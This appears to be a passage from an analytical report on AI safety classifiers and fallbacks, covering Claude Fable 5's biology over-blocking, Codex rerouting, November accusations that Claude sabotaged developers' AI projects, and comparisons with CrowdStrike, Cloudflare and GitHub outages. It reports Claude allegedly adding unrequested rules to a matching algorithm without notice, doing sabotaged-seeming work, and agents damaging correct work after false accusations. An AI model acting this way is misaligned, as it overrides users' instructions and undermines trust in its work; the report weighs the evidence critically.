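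The day after Fable 5 launched, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards switched the chat to a weaker model. By the time the journalist's article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a biology student would have seen far more fallbacks than that, for the same reason that security workers get more wrong blocks than other users.

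Anthropic had expected this problem, so it didn't have to search for the cause. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for either harmful or harmless purposes. Anthropic announced the update on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

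If the new classifier is right about the requests it now allows, at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were mistakes, so the first version's precision (the share of blocked requests that Anthropic intended to block) was at most about 15%. Many of the requests Anthropic intended to block came from legitimate researchers, so the share of blocked requests that came from people planning harm was probably far smaller.

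Such low precision can still be reasonable, because a user whose harmless question goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 usually gets a decent answer. Wrong blocks do more harm when that model isn't good enough for the task, or when the request comes through the API, where a flagged request could get no answer. Anthropic's announcement also gives no miss rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier, which blocks much less, lets more dangerous requests through.

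The weaker model protected users throughout the two months by answering flagged questions in Anthropic's apps without offering Fable 5's full biology skills. Anthropic also tested the replacement before loosening the block. In June it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, but it gave no date to help users decide whether to wait or switch to a competitor.

After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and offered biology researchers verified access instead.

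Anthropic loosened the safeguards again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In early testing, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only kinds of block, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

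If Fable 5.1 blocked as many biology requests as the August version of Fable 5, biology blocks were down to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible, because a better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, but these numbers measure only how often the classifier blocks requests.

The biology change took about thirty times as long as the change to the hidden limits. Anthropic could change the hidden limits in June by sending flagged requests to a response it already used, but to allow more biology questions, it had to retrain a classifier and check that dangerous requests still triggered it. A plan for a quick rollback should therefore specify whether the company will change the response to flagged requests or which requests the classifier flags.

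### The sabotage accusations in November

In late November, several developers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their AI projects. The behavior they alleged was very similar to the hidden limits of June.

On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, posted that Claude models try to sabotage research at every stage. The post drew nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built a tool that sends work meant for Claude to a model from OpenAI or Google instead.

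Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude, using 24,000 training steps, and the other with Google's Gemini Neon, using only 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects and reported that it found damage in every codebase Claude had edited. He also reported that removing Claude's changes made one system run 1.6 times faster.

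Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* describes a third complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper.AI. He alleged that Claude had quietly added rules to his matching algorithm to neutralise preferences about skin colour and had blocked a model for estimating intelligence.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied the central charge, writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed the behaviour to excessive caution, saying that in long sessions Claude is too strict in applying rules it has set for itself. Anthropic had noticed this internally, particularly with Claude Opus 5.5. Arbus also denied that the company deliberately degrades answers about AI research, apart from the two days in June, which he called a mistake. The original system card shows that Anthropic had designed the June limits to work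 that way, although Clubic describes the episode as a technical problem.

None of the accusations is based on a controlled test. Astropulse's comparison involved one project, and two models given the same project can produce very different code by chance. Someone who audits code for damage will tend to find some. To interpret the result, we would need to know what the same audit would find in code written by Gemini Neon or a person. The faster running time suggests that Claude's changes were inefficient, which is also true of ordinary bad code.

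Some accusers also reported that Claude had admitted its mistakes when they confronted it. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that AI models readily confess under pressure, even when their earlier decisions were sound. Many agents showed the same weakness in the experiment described earlier, damaging correct work after they were falsely accused.

Anthropic's denial isn't proof either, because Anthropic is the accused company. The denial is also fairly narrow, since a model that nobody trained to sabotage work could still do that work badly, or quietly override an instruction it considered unethical. If Kozloski's account is accurate, excessive caution would explain why Claude added the rules, but he would still have received software that differed from what he asked for, without notice.

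A better test would give Claude and another model the same 20 AI research projects and have reviewers compare the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models were equally good, Claude would do worse on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. That result would show a difference in quality, but it wouldn't show sabotage. The testers would also need 20 ordinary programming projects of similar difficulty. If Claude did badly only on AI research, the cause would probably be specific to that subject, though the test couldn't distinguish a hidden safeguard from excessive caution.

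By 28 November, nobody had identified a hidden safeguard that Anthropic could withdraw. The company acknowledged that it openly limits some Fable 5.2 abilities that could speed up AI development. Its June decision probably made the accusations easier to believe, because users knew it had once weakened answers without telling them. Developers who add a hidden guardrail can expect people to blame it later for failures it didn't cause.

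### Rerouted requests in Codex

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback in Codex earlier in the year. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, so it added classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send risky traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might also flag work unrelated to security.

At first, Codex didn't show every user a message when it switched to the fallback. When OpenAI published its explanation, only an early test version of the command-line program displayed one, and the company promised to add it to all its other programs within days. Unlike Anthropic, which had intended to hide its limits on model development, OpenAI didn't intend to hide the fallback. But the effect was similar for developers whose program displayed no message, because the answers could get worse for no apparent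 reason.

OpenAI switched flagged users to an older model so they could keep working, and those who passed an identity check could regain the newer one. OpenAI kept this fallback and invited users to report wrong decisions with a feedback command, but users can report a wrong switch only if they know it happened. OpenAI should have had the message about the switch ready in every program before turning on the classifiers.

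### Older protective software

Companies that run ordinary security software have also had to withdraw faulty protections. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 are useful comparisons because each involved a different weakness in how a company releases or removes a protection.

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. In July 2024 it sent out new data for detecting a particular attack technique. The data was incompatible with the program on customers' machines, and Windows computers around the world crashed. The company withdrew the faulty file the same day, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. But many that had crashed couldn't start normally to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but not this kind of data. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing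 each new classifier carefully while sending changes to its prompt or block rules to everyone at once.

Google Cloud's failure in June 2025 began in a system that checks whether requests are authorised and within the customer's quota. Engineers had added a new check containing faulty code that ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. A policy of that kind then arrived with some fields left blank and spread across the world within seconds, which made the checking system crash repeatedly. The system failed closed, so customers' requests failed while it was down. Google used an off switch it had built for the new check, but one large region recovered more slowly because so many servers restarted at once. Releasing the code in stages had given little protection because the faulty part hadn't run during any of them. A staged guardrail rollout has the same weakness if nobody plants dangerous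 actions to trigger the guardrail.

An off switch caused a failure in December 2025 at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Engineers were changing the company's firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web framework. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned it off by disabling a rule through a system that updates every server within seconds. They had never used that off switch on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, but a later step still tried to read the rule's result, and many websites returned errors until the engineers reversed the change less than an hour later. Software around an AI agent can depend on a guardrail in the same way, for example if it waits for the guardrail's verdict before running each tool call. Engineers therefore need to test the off switch on every kind of rule they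 may want to withdraw.

In January 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, reported that some emergency rules left over from past attacks had blocked ordinary visitors, who saw messages about making too many requests. The rules had no expiry dates, so nobody had to decide whether they were still needed. GitHub learned of the problem from users' complaints, traced the blocks through several layers of protection and removed the outdated rules, while keeping its other defences running.

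Fable 5's classifiers share some of these weaknesses. Anthropic says they check every user's requests, so a mistake like the one about protein can affect everyone at once. The first biology classifier was also an emergency measure with no end date, but Anthropic, unlike GitHub, kept working on its replacement.

The two cases differ most in how easily the failure is detected. A crashed computer is obvious to its user, but a classifier that blocks slightly too much produces the same kind of message as one that works well, so somebody has to review the blocked requests to tell the difference. If an update raised a guardrail's false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.6%, a company would need about 19,500 harmless actions in each group to detect the rise reliably, by the same formula as before, and more if the errors cluster. Collecting them would take about a week with 300 sessions a day, 20 checked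 actions per session and half the sessions in each group.

GitHub's case is therefore the closest to an AI guardrail that blocks too much. Its rules affected a minority of visitors, and the rest had no reason to suspect a problem. But the people it blocked saw an error message and could complain, whereas users affected by Anthropic's hidden limits received an answer that looked normal.
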